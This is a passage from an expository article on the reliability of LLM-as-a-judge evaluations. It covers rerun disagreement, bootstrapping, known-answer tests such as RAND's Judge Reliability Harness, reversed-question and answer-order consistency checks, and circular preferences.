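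The rebuilt version also had faults before release. At one point the choice of wordings alternated in step with the correct answers, so the answer could be predicted from the wording alone. Bellibatlu and colleagues found such faults by testing how well a rule could score without doing the task. They have fixed these, but no independent reviewer has yet confirmed that the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs mean the same thing. If some don't, part of the measured sensitivity comes from the judge reasonably answering a different question.

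### Why published rates differ so much

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0. The judges compared answers from ten models with those of a fixed baseline on Arena-Hard and a similar benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Average disagreement between reruns ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2.

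These averages combine many items with stable verdicts and a few with very unstable ones. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once in ten runs on 12.5% of comparisons. On those comparisons, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time, so the overall disagreement rate was about 5% (0.125 × 0.396). Among such comparisons, the rate was similar for all four judges, at 34% to 40%, and the judges differed mainly in how many comparisons had verdicts that changed.

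In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI judges compare 29 pairs of closely matched answers 50 times each, and reported the "flip rate", which is the share of runs that went against the majority verdict. It averaged 13.6% at temperature 1. At temperature 0, it fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. The flip rate differs from how often two runs disagree. If 20% of runs go against the majority on an item with two possible verdicts, two randomly chosen runs will disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

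With three possible verdicts, an average flip rate of 13.6% against the majority verdict implies an average rerun disagreement between about 14% and 24%. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of the flips come from a preference for one position.

At the other extreme, *CLEV* (2025) had a GPT judge mark each of 100 factual answers true or false five times, and no verdict changed. The table compares these results on the same measure.

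| Source | Task | Temperature | Rerun disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CLEV* | True or false, 100 factual answers | Apparently 0 | 0% |
| Ayyagari | Ten models against a fixed baseline | 0 | 0.13% to 9.7% |
| Yorke, label only | Two closely matched models | 0 | 2.0% to 7.0% |
| Yorke, with reasoning | Two closely matched models | 0 | 17.7% to 21.2% |
| Yagubyan | 29 closely matched pairs | 1 | About 14% to 24% |

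Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of answers. Yorke deliberately chose two models with a published result near 50%, and Yagubyan also looked for close pairs. Ayyagari's ten candidates on Arena-Hard were all compared with an early version of GPT-4, so more of the comparisons were likely to be one-sided. Checking a factual answer usually leaves even less room for doubt, but scores on factual tasks can still vary. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found poor agreement between repeated runs across several text-generation tasks in *Rating Roulette*, and describe the ratings as almost arbitrary in the worst cases.

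Yorke suggests that the output format may be the main reason for the gap with Ayyagari, because the label-only setups fall within Ayyagari's range. This can't be the whole explanation, since Ayyagari's judges also gave their reasoning before each verdict. But Yorke's default prompt also requires the judge to write its own answer to the question first, which creates more places for two runs to diverge. Each of Yorke's outcomes also combines two verdicts, so a change in either one can turn a tie into a win.

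Caching may have lowered Ayyagari's figures. A provider that stores replies can return an old one when it receives the same prompt again, which makes the judge appear more consistent than it is. A new framing has a new prompt, so the provider has no stored reply for it. Caching therefore lowers disagreement between reruns but not between framings, and the calculation wrongly counts some of the judge's random variation as an effect of the framing. Evaluators should turn caching off if the provider allows it.

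### How many repeats to run

Measuring excess change requires at least two runs of each setup. In the earlier example with eight setups and 400 answers, a second run would raise the cost from about $96 to $192. Two runs give only one pair to compare, while five runs give 10 pairs and ten runs give 45. The extra pairs are not independent, but they make it easier to see which items the judge rates inconsistently across runs.

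Recommendations for the number of runs vary because the repeats serve different purposes. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for anyone publishing a leaderboard. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needs 3 runs to match the majority over all 50 runs 90% of the time, and 11 runs to match it 95% of the time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that one or two runs were enough to score essays reliably, because scores varied much more between essays than between repeated runs on the same essay.

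If only the overall score matters, repeats often add little. For pass/fail items, let $D$ be the rerun disagreement, $N$ the number of items and $R$ the number of runs averaged. The standard error from the judge's random variation is then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{judge}} = \sqrt{\frac{D}{2NR}}.$$

With 200 items and a rerun disagreement of 5%, the standard error from the judge's random variation is 1.1 points for one run and 0.5 points for the average of five. But a score of 70% on 200 items has a total standard error of about 3.2 points, mostly from which items happen to be in the benchmark. Averaging five runs reduces that total only to 3.1. If rerun disagreement is 21%, averaging five runs reduces it to 2.5, which may justify the extra runs.

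Ayyagari's results show the same limit on real leaderboards. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models on Arena-Hard were too close to separate statistically, and the number was still six after averaging out the judge's random variation. Separating them would require more prompts rather than more runs.

Repeated judgments are more valuable for measuring how a framing changes the score on one fixed set of answers. Item sampling adds no error to that measurement, so the judge's random variation is the main source of error.

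Repeated runs also help when individual verdicts matter, for example when a safety team reviews every failed answer. Here it makes sense to judge every item a few times, then do more runs on those whose verdicts changed. Some items will never reach a stable verdict. For the less steady half of Yagubyan's items, 15 runs were needed to match the 50-run majority 90% of the time, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. If a judge passes an answer in 26 of 50 runs, recording 0.52 is more informative than recording a pass.

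More runs won't correct a judge that is consistently wrong. As *LLM Judges as Raters* puts it, "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

### Bootstrapping over items

A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in a result by repeatedly resampling the data. To calculate an interval for excess change:

1. Draw as many items as the benchmark contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
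2. For each item drawn, keep all of its verdicts from every run of both setups.
3. Recalculate the change rate between the setups, both rerun disagreements and the excess change.
4. Repeat this several thousand times (Yorke used 20,000) and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Resampling must keep each item's verdicts together, because ten verdicts on one answer are not ten independent pieces of evidence about the benchmark. Resampling them separately would usually make the interval too narrow. Some items are also related. The 250 relevance items in JudgeSense come from only 50 topics, so Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated the analysis by resampling whole topics instead of items. Their conclusions did not change, but the difference could be large in a benchmark with many near-duplicate questions.

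To compare two models, the evaluator should draw the same items for both in each resample and calculate the difference between their scores. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap is less sensitive, because it doesn't account for both models usually doing worse on the same hard items. The resampling should also match how the benchmark calculates its score. If the published score uses one run, the evaluator should draw one verdict at random for each item in step 2. If it averages five runs, the evaluator should draw five verdicts with replacement from each item's runs and average them.

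The resulting interval applies only to the setups the evaluator ran. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that standard confidence intervals leave out variation due to prompt wording, temperature and choice of judge, and that the problem gets worse with more data. A benchmark with 10,000 items can have a very narrow interval around a score that would fall by four points if the judge stopped explaining its verdicts.

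## Testing a judge on cases whose correct verdict is known

Yorke's reruns measured how often GPT-4.1 changed its verdicts, but they couldn't show which verdicts were right, because nobody had graded the answers. An evaluator can avoid a round of human grading by using known-answer tests, which are items built so that the correct verdict, or the correct change of verdict, is known in advance. For example, an answer that meets a criterion should fail after the evaluator inserts a clear violation, but should still pass if the evaluator only adds blank lines.

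### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, present free software from RAND that generates known-answer tests and runs a judge on them. A run has five steps:

1. Load the seed items. Each has a request, a response and an expected verdict, which usually comes from human labels.
2. Generate edits. A language model rewrites each response according to the instructions for the test.
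3. Validate the edits. For some tests, a second model checks that the edited response deserves the verdict it is supposed to get. A person can also accept, correct or reject each item.
4. Run the judge on the items that remain.
5. Compute the pass rate for each test, which is the share of items where the judge's verdict matches the expected one.

If the data has no labels, RAND's *User Guide* offers the option to use the judge's own first grades as the expected verdicts. The tests then measure only consistency, so a judge that wrongly passes both an answer and its paraphrase gets full marks.

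The table summarises the tests, which RAND's *Reliability Tests* defines in more detail.

| Test | What the software does | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed label | Rewrites the answer to contradict the original, with the same topic and tone | The opposite one |
| Layout (three tests) | Adds blank lines, scatters extra spaces or indents lines | The same |
| Paraphrase | Keeps the meaning and changes the words | The same |
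| Length (two tests) | Expands or condenses the answer without changing its facts | The same |
| Duplicates | Submits the unedited answer several times | The same |
| Score levels | Writes new answers aimed at each level of a rating scale | The level aimed at |
| Agent violation | Edits an agent's transcript so that it breaks the rubric | Fail |
| Agent compliance | Edits a transcript as little as possible so that it meets the rubric | Pass |

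The last three tests need the most complex software. To fill each level of a rating scale, the software gives the generator examples from that level and asks it for a new answer. If the validator assigns the answer to a different level, the software raises the temperature and tries again. For agent transcripts, one model plans which messages to change and another rewrites them one at a time. A third keeps a summary of the altered conversation so that later edits fit the earlier ones, and a fourth can check the result.

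### Results on four benchmarks

Dev and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025 as judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. They took ten seed items from each of three benchmarks: FORTRESS (misuse that threatens public safety), HarmBench, and Persuade (school essays scored from 1 to 6). Some of the published percentages imply larger samples, such as fifteen items for most HarmBench tests. The table gives the pass rates, averaged over the four judges.

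| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | Persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited duplicates | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Blank lines | 72.5% | 61.7% | 35.0% |
| Extra spaces | 82.5% | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| Indentation | 80.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Shorter version | 72.5% | – | 47.5% |
| Reversed label | 50.0% | 63.3% | – |
| Score levels | – | – | 68.0% |

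Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disrupt judges more than wording changes do. The first row of the table weakens that conclusion. The software compares each verdict with the expected label, not with the judge's verdict on the original answer. A judge that always scores essays one point below the human label would therefore fail every layout test, even if layout had no effect on it. On Persuade, the judges missed the expected score on unedited essays about as often as on reformatted ones. HarmBench gives better evidence that layout changes disrupt judges, since pass rates there were 7 to 18 points lower with layout edits than without. On FORTRESS, layout edits disrupted the judges less than paraphrases did.

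The size of the errors on Persuade suggests that blank lines affect the judges' scores. The judges missed the expected score by 1.3 points on average when the essays had extra blank lines, compared with 0.8 points for unedited duplicates. To measure such an effect properly, an evaluator should compare the judge's verdicts before and after the edit and subtract how much its verdicts differ when it is rerun on the same text.

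Exact matching also makes the essay judges look worse than they are. On the score-level test, GPT-4o matched the intended level for 24 of 31 essays, and its average error implies that it was off by one point on each of the other seven.

The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, gives agents harmful multi-step tasks. Dev and colleagues used 16 transcripts for each of the two agent tests. They replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 because Sonnet's scores often contradicted its written reasoning.

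| Judge | Inserted violations caught | Compliant transcripts passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 15 of 16 (93.75%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 15 of 16 (93.75%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 (68.75%) | 15 of 16 (93.75%) |

On these figures, Claude is too lenient and Gemini too strict, although both judged 26 of the 32 transcripts correctly. This is a good reason to report the two tests separately. But the gap between GPT-4o's 87.5% and Claude's 68.75% is only three transcripts. If Claude missed the same two violations as GPT-4o and three more, the two judges disagreed on just those three. With two equally good judges, all three disagreements would favor the same judge a quarter of the time.

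### How much does 9 out of 10 settle?

The usual formula for a 95% interval, the pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails on samples this small. For 9 passes out of 10 it gives 71% to 109%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on Wilson for pass/fail data. With $\hat p$ as the observed pass rate, $n$ as the number of items and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

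$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

If a judge gets 9 out of 10 known cases right, the 95% Wilson interval for its true accuracy is 59.6% to 98.2%, so it might get four in ten such cases wrong, or almost none. Even 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true accuracy of 72%. With 90 out of 100, the interval narrows to 83% to 94%.

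Pooling a judge's results across tests helps less than it seems to. Verdicts on eight edits of the same answer are not independent, so adding seed items helps more than adding kinds of edit.

Dev and colleagues kept their samples small partly because editing every item costs money, and partly so that people could review the results. The reviewers accepted the generated items for FORTRESS, HarmBench and Persuade without changes. On AgentHarm they edited 14 of the 16 transcripts with inserted violations, but only 2 of the 16 compliant ones. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4o's safety training, which made it less likely to write violations. Known-answer tests therefore reduce human work but don't eliminate it, and they may save the least work on safety benchmarks, where the generator has to produce harmful material.

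### Checking the tests themselves

A failed test can mean a bad judge or a bad item. On FORTRESS, the judges passed only half of the reversed-label tests. They may have missed real reversals, or some answers may have contradicted the original but still deserved the same verdict.

Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, separate three conditions that a generated test has to meet:

- The planned edit and its expected effect must suit the criterion. Layout has nothing to do with whether a summary is faithful to its source, but it does affect whether the summary looks professional. Extra detail should lower a score for concision and may raise one for coverage.
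- The edited text must actually contain the planned edit.
- The expected effect must hold for that particular text.

Ludwick and Hsiao ran RAND's harness on five criteria with human review switched off, and checked each condition by a majority vote of three GPT-5.2 verdicts. Of the 35 combinations of edit and criterion, 25 made sense. Overall, 61% of the potential items met all three conditions, compared with about 85% of the items from the sensible combinations. If the other 15% of those items have wrong expected verdicts, even a perfect judge would score about 85%.

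In Ludwick and Hsiao's own system, an agent reads the criterion and devises edits suited to it. For toxicity, it took a neutral summary of a council meeting and added a remark that a neighbourhood association functions at the level of a daycare room. The toxicity score shouldn't fall after this edit, even though the remark contains no swearing. A slightly smaller share of this system's items, 57%, met all three conditions.

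The tailored tests were much better at distinguishing good judges from bad ones. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 judge models by their pass rates on tests of faithfulness, and again by how well their scores matched human labels on a separate benchmark. The two rankings correlated at 0.85 for the tailored tests and 0.10 for RAND's. Part of the difference may come from sample size, since there were 165 tailored tests and only 55 from RAND. But judges of very different quality also had similarly high pass rates on RAND's tests, so a high pass rate on generic edits is weak evidence that a judge grades well.

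The validator can bias the results too. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) studies pairs of sentences that test grammar, and warns that a validator with the same preferences as the tested model will select the items that model already gets right. Similarly, if the validator and the judge both miss a subtle violation, the validator will reject the item as a failed edit, and the judge is never tested on it. One sample configuration in RAND's guide uses GPT-4o mini to write, validate and judge the edits. A validator from a different model family is safer, and a person should read some of the rejected items as well as the accepted ones.

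The label and the judge's instructions must also concern the same question. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) altered a fact in the evidence that models used to write answers, then labelled each answer by whether it adopted the altered fact. The judges, however, were told to look for any factual error, so a judge that found a different, genuine error would appear to have raised a false alarm. Only about half of the answers adopted the altered fact, so planting an error in the answer itself is more reliable.

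### Tests with nothing to detect

A judge that compares two identical answers should declare a tie. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, call any other verdict "dark current", after the current that a light sensor produces in darkness. These tests need no generator or validator, because a program can copy the text.

Usami and colleagues used 102 answers from RewardBench 2, a benchmark of better and worse answers to the same prompts. Two Qwen judges compared each answer with its own copy, once under neutral instructions and once under stricter ones that called for more ties. Neither judge named a winner under either set. With no failures in $n$ independent items, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is 2.9% for 102 items and 26% for ten. In a later run on the same answers, gpt-oss-120b named a winner in 2 of 102 cases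 under the neutral instructions, for an upper bound of 6.0%.

Blank answers need a separate count. Llama 3.1 8B returned a tie on all 40 pairs of ordinary text but named a winner on all 80 pairs that were empty or contained only spaces. These failures come from how the setup handles blank input, so the combined failure rate of 67% would wrongly suggest that the judge constantly picks winners without a reason. A program can catch blank answers before they reach the judge.

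Identical copies are also the easiest ties for a judge to recognize. Qwen2.5-14B declared a tie on all 40 ordinary copies, but named a winner in 99% of comparisons between differently worded answers that met the same checklist. Some of those preferences may be legitimate, since nobody had established that the answers were equally good.

Code allows a stricter test. Usami and colleagues built 96 small programming items, each with a reference program, an equivalent program written differently, and a faulty program. They checked the programs on every permitted input. Three newer judges each rated the reference and equivalent programs as equal on all 96 items.

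A judge that always declares a tie would pass all these tests, so evaluators also need pairs with a real difference. On the RewardBench items, Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer in 59% of comparisons under the stricter instructions, down from 82%. Its ties rose from 1 to 67 out of 204, while wrong choices fell from 35 to 16. Two newer judges lost less than 3 percentage points under the same instructions.

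A good average can also hide a weak category. Under the strict instructions, another Qwen judge agreed with the benchmark's labels in 80% of comparisons on a larger set of 485 items, but in only 38% of the comparisons that tested whether responses followed precise instructions. Known-answer tests should cover the same kinds of task as the benchmark, with separate results for each kind.

For pass/fail judges, the nearest equivalent is an answer with no content. *Judging the Judges* (2024) reports that dummy answers such as "Yes" and "Sure" easily fooled some judges. An answer of "Sure" should clearly fail a criterion that requires a correct date. But if the criterion only prohibits false claims about drug X, the correct verdict depends on whether non-answers are allowed to pass.

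### Minimal pairs for one framing decision

A minimal pair is two answers that differ in only one respect. If a framing decision concerns that respect, the verdicts on the two answers show which reading the judge applies.

Suppose the judge has a fact sheet which states that a bottle of X holds 50 millilitres, belongs in the refrigerator and keeps for 28 days after opening. The user asks how long X keeps once opened, and the criterion is that the answer makes no false claim about X. The pair is:

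- **Direct answer:** "A bottle of X keeps for 28 days after opening. Store it in the refrigerator."
- **Non-answer:** "A bottle of X holds 50 millilitres of liquid. Store it in the refrigerator."

Both are true, concern the right drug, and have nearly the same length and tone, but only the first answers the question. A third version is a control: "A bottle of X keeps for 90 days after opening. Store it in the refrigerator." It is false and should fail under either reading.

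| Direct answer | Non-answer | False control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Fail | The judge lets non-answers pass |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | The judge fails non-answers |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | The judge misses false claims, so its reading remains unclear |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | The judge is too strict in general, or the program misreads its replies |
| Any other pattern | | | A faulty item, a mistake by the judge or random variation |

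A single set of three could mislead, so an evaluator should write about twenty on different subjects. If 18 of them show the first pattern, the Wilson interval for that pattern is 70% to 97%. If the sets split evenly between the first two patterns, rerunning them will help to explain why. The judge's reading probably depends on the subject if each set shows the same pattern again, but it is unstable if the patterns change.

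The non-answer has no correct verdict until the rubric specifies how to grade it. The same is true of many of the deliberately borderline items that Rao and Callison-Burch describe, which include polite refusals that don't answer the question. Once the author adds a rule that non-answers fail, the correct verdict is "fail", and the same twenty sets can be used to test whether the judge follows the rule.

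An evaluator can also use the sets to check two judge setups before rescoring a whole benchmark with them. When the instructions change from passing non-answers to failing them, the twenty non-answers should change from pass to fail, and the other forty answers should keep their verdicts. If some direct answers also start to fail, the new wording has made the judge stricter in general, and the change in the benchmark score would overstate the effect of the decision to fail non-answers. Incidental wording had large effects in Zhang's experiment, so this check is worth the sixty extra verdicts per setup.

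A language model can also write test cases with known verdicts. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) prompts a model to make the smallest edit that causes an answer to fail one criterion while still meeting all the others. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) adds a check that the edited answer fails only the intended criteria, and discards answers that can't be repaired. From 1,500 starting items, this produced 1,498 usable answers that fail one criterion and 1,409 that fail several criteria of different types.

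A graded series of cases shows where a judge draws the line better than a pair does. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) has a model damage texts to known degrees of severity and uses the severity as the label. To test partial compliance, an evaluator could write five versions of an answer, meeting from one to all five parts of a five-part requirement, and note where the verdict changes from fail to pass. If the judge passes answers that meet four parts on one subject but only those that meet all five on another, the rubric needs to state the cut-off.

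## Checking a judge's verdicts against one another

Someone has to write or edit the items in a known-answer test. An evaluator can avoid this work by asking a judge related questions about the benchmark's own answers. A judge that calls a text toxic shouldn't also call it non-toxic, and a judge that prefers answer A to answer B should still prefer A when B comes first. If two such verdicts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, though the evaluator may not know which.

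### Reversed questions

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 judges whether a text has a property and, in a separate but otherwise identical prompt, whether it lacks that property. The judges assessed whether 1,000 answers were truthful, whether 1,000 texts were toxic, whether 1,000 sentences were grammatical, and whether 300 responses to harmful requests gave "actionable, concrete guidance". Each judge reasoned briefly and then answered yes or no.

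Let $p_{11}$ be the share of items where the judge answers yes to both questions, and $p_{00}$ the share where it answers no to both. Then

$$\text{inconsistency} = p_{11} + p_{00}.$$

Here are two invented judges that each assess 100 texts for toxicity.

| | "Non-toxic?" Yes | "Non-toxic?" No |
|---|---|---|
| **"Toxic?" Yes** | Judge A: 18, Judge B: 10 | Judge A: 40, Judge B: 40 |
| **"Toxic?" No** | Judge A: 40, Judge B: 40 | Judge A: 2, Judge B: 10 |

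Each judge contradicts itself on 20 texts. Judge A's contradictions are nearly all double yeses, while Judge B's are split evenly between double yeses and double noes, as random mistakes would be. A judge's leaning towards yes is how far its share of yes answers exceeds one half, which equals $(p_{11} - p_{00})/2$. It is 8 percentage points for Judge A and zero for Judge B.

The leaning affects the score. Judge A labels 58 texts toxic when the question is "toxic?", but 42 when the question is "non-toxic?" and each no counts as toxic. Judge B labels 50 toxic either way. Inconsistency is therefore the share of verdicts that change between the two wordings, and the net change in the score is twice the leaning.

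A judge that guesses at random would put 25 texts in each cell, for an inconsistency rate of 50%. A much higher rate must have another cause. The judge may give the same answer to nearly every question, or it may overlook the "non-" and so answer yes twice for toxic texts and no twice for the rest.

The table shows some of the results, with inconsistency averaged over the four tasks.

| Judge | Inconsistency | Leaning towards yes (points) |
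|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.69% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.77% | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 7.61% | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.89% | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.42% | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.51% | −18.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.29% | +0.2 |

All four Llama models leaned towards yes and all four OpenAI models towards no, while the Qwen models were split. Hwang and colleagues treat this as a trait of each model family. With 3,300 items per judge, most of these leanings are probably not due to chance, but all except Qwen 2.5 3B's are small.

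A judge's overall leaning can also be small because large leanings on different tasks cancel out. Llama 3.2 1B's overall leaning was close to zero, yet it contradicted itself on 91.6% of the grammar items, far more than it would have by guessing. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 70.9% of the toxicity items but only 4.3% of the grammar items. An evaluator therefore needs to run the test on the benchmark's own criteria.

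Hwang and colleagues reran an unchanged question for only one of their 14 judges, GPT-5-mini. Its verdicts disagreed on 0.8% of items over three runs, so about 5 percentage points of its inconsistency come from reversing the question. The other 13 judges have no baseline for separating the effect of reversal from run-to-run variation.

If the two questions are exact opposites, each contradiction contains exactly one wrong answer. The error rate, averaged over both wordings, is then at least half the inconsistency, or 2.8% for GPT-5-mini. But the questions may not be exact opposites. "Not toxic" means only that a text isn't toxic, while "non-toxic" can suggest that it is positively harmless, and a mildly rude comment might be neither toxic nor harmless. An evasive answer may be neither truthful nor what most people would call "not truthful". A judge that answers no to both questions may be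 reporting a middle category that the yes/no format doesn't allow.

Such cases can reveal a framing decision. One response in the study described a plan to steal from a charity by setting up a fake one and soliciting donations on social media. Asked whether the response gave actionable, concrete guidance, GPT-5 answered no because the description was too vague. Asked whether the response avoided giving such guidance, it again answered no, because the response described a specific tactic. Hwang and colleagues interpret this as the judge inventing reasons to fit its answer. The two answers also show that the criterion doesn't specify how much detail makes guidance "concrete", so the judge could use a different cut-off each time. Reading the double yeses and double noes is a quick way to find such missing cut-offs.

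The test can't detect a reading that the judge applies consistently. In the wrong-subject case, a literal judge would find no false claim about drug X and would also confirm that the answer is free of false claims about X. Its inconsistency would be 0%, even if the benchmark's author wanted the answer to fail.

### Swapping the order of two answers

A pairwise judge makes the equivalent contradiction when it chooses the first answer in both orders, or the second in both. Here too, contradictions can be common even when the judge leans only slightly toward one position. *Reliability without Validity* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro favored one position on MT-Bench by only 0.2 percentage points. But Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that the same judge contradicted itself on 25% of closely matched pairs.

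Feng and colleagues designed their test suite, SAGE, to score judges without any human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts per question and 19,500 in total, for less than $7 with a cheap model. Write $y_{ij}=1$ if the judge prefers answer $i$ when it comes before answer $j$, −1 if it prefers $j$, and 0 for a tie. The instability on one question is the share of pairs whose two verdicts don't match:

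$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}\left[\,y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji}\,\right].$$

In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability, and instability ranged from 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 27.9% for Claude 3 Haiku. In the hard version, all six answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and instability rose to 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat and 57.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

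People reached 33.2% on a sample of the hard questions, but Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so that figure measures how often two people disagree rather than how often one person would change their mind. The judges' figures include random variation because the judges ran at their default temperatures and nobody subtracted the disagreement between reruns.

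With that correction, some newer judges do much better. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the order within 439 pairs. For each of five language models from 2026, the swap changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond the disagreement found by rerunning the judge, compared with 37 and 21 in 100 for two models from 2024.

Position bias persists, though. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. All eight were biased by position, one of them in 24% of its verdicts, even though their instructions were to ignore the order. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons of summaries, and in 87% of these it chose the second summary in both orders.

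A judge that reverses its verdict when the order changes may not have been guessing. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges chose between a research design and a version with a planted flaw. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound design in only one order, its explanation identified the flaw 92% of the time. Comparing the explanations from both orders may show why the verdict changed. If the judge cites the flaw in one order and the flawed design's ambition in the other, the rubric probably needs to specify which matters more.

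A judge that often reverses its verdict when a pair's order is swapped can still rank texts about as well as a more consistent judge. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small judges rank 200 school texts by how easy they are to understand, and 200 student essays by quality. On the school texts, Gemma 3 4B kept the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Consistency on the quarter of pairs furthest apart in human ratings strongly predicted ranking accuracy (a correlation of 0.90), while consistency on the closest quarter predicted it only weakly (0.25).

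Evaluators should report reversals separately for clear and close pairs. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs still matter on a leaderboard where the top models have similar scores.

### Circular preferences

A judge that picks the same winner in every pair, regardless of which answer comes first, can still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen when the judge changes its criterion between comparisons. It might prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is more complete, and C to A because C is shorter. Each verdict is defensible, but no ranking fits all three. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which cycles come from mixing several individually coherent rankings.

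Feng and colleagues measure this with a second score, the smallest number of a question's 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. The score is less informative about cycles than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from order reversals. Every pair with contradictory verdicts needs at least one change, so the score can't be lower than 15 times the instability. On the hard questions, that minimum is 3.75 changes per question for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the actual score is 4.08. For GPT-5-Chat, the minimum is 6.54 and the score is 6.70. The order reversals may hide some cycles, because a pair with contradictory verdicts can be made to fit a ranking in either direction.

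To test whether shifting criteria cause the contradictions, Feng and colleagues had the judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to all 15 pairs. Instability fell by 16.1% and the number of changes needed fell by 11.0%. This suggests that judges sometimes change their criteria between pairs, although writing a rubric also gives the judge more opportunity to reason. Most of the inconsistency remained, so either it has other causes or the rubrics still left room for interpretation.

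Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, counted cycles directly. Four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. With $n$ summaries, the cycle rate for a document is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{number of circular triples}}{\binom{n}{3}}.$$

Eight summaries make 56 triples. If every verdict were a coin toss, a quarter of the triples would be circular on average, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs form a cycle. For coherence, the judges' average rates of circular triples were only 0.8% to 4.1%, but between a third and half of the documents had at least one cycle. On one document, 30.4% of Mistral Small's triples were circular, above the 25% expected from coin tosses.

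The share of documents with a cycle depends partly on the number of summaries per document, because one circular triple out of 56 is enough for a document to be counted. The cycles were concentrated in a few documents, and this result is more useful because an evaluator can read those documents to find out what influenced the judge's verdicts. Removing the cycles mathematically did not reliably bring the rankings closer to human ones.

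Contradictions that involve ties are more common and often harmless. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) also counts it as a contradiction when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie. Brocai and Becker, who treated order reversals as ties, found such patterns in 3.6% to 29.3% of triples, depending on the judge and the texts, and practically no true cycles. These patterns can be reasonable, because A may be slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, with only the combined difference large enough to count as a win.

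Cycles are a particular problem for benchmarks that, like Arena-Hard, compare every candidate with one fixed baseline. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three models were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, averaging over all instructions removed the cycles, but the ranking still depended on which model was the baseline. Comparing every pair of models gave rankings closer to those from human votes.

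A judge that always chose the longer answer would get a perfect score on both of SAGE's measures. It would have no order reversals, and it would have no cycles because answers can always be ranked by length.

### Does the overall verdict follow from the criteria?

Some judges rate an answer on several criteria and then give an overall verdict. If the rubric defines quality by those criteria, the ratings should largely determine the verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "schematic adherence" for the extent to which the ratings determine the verdict.

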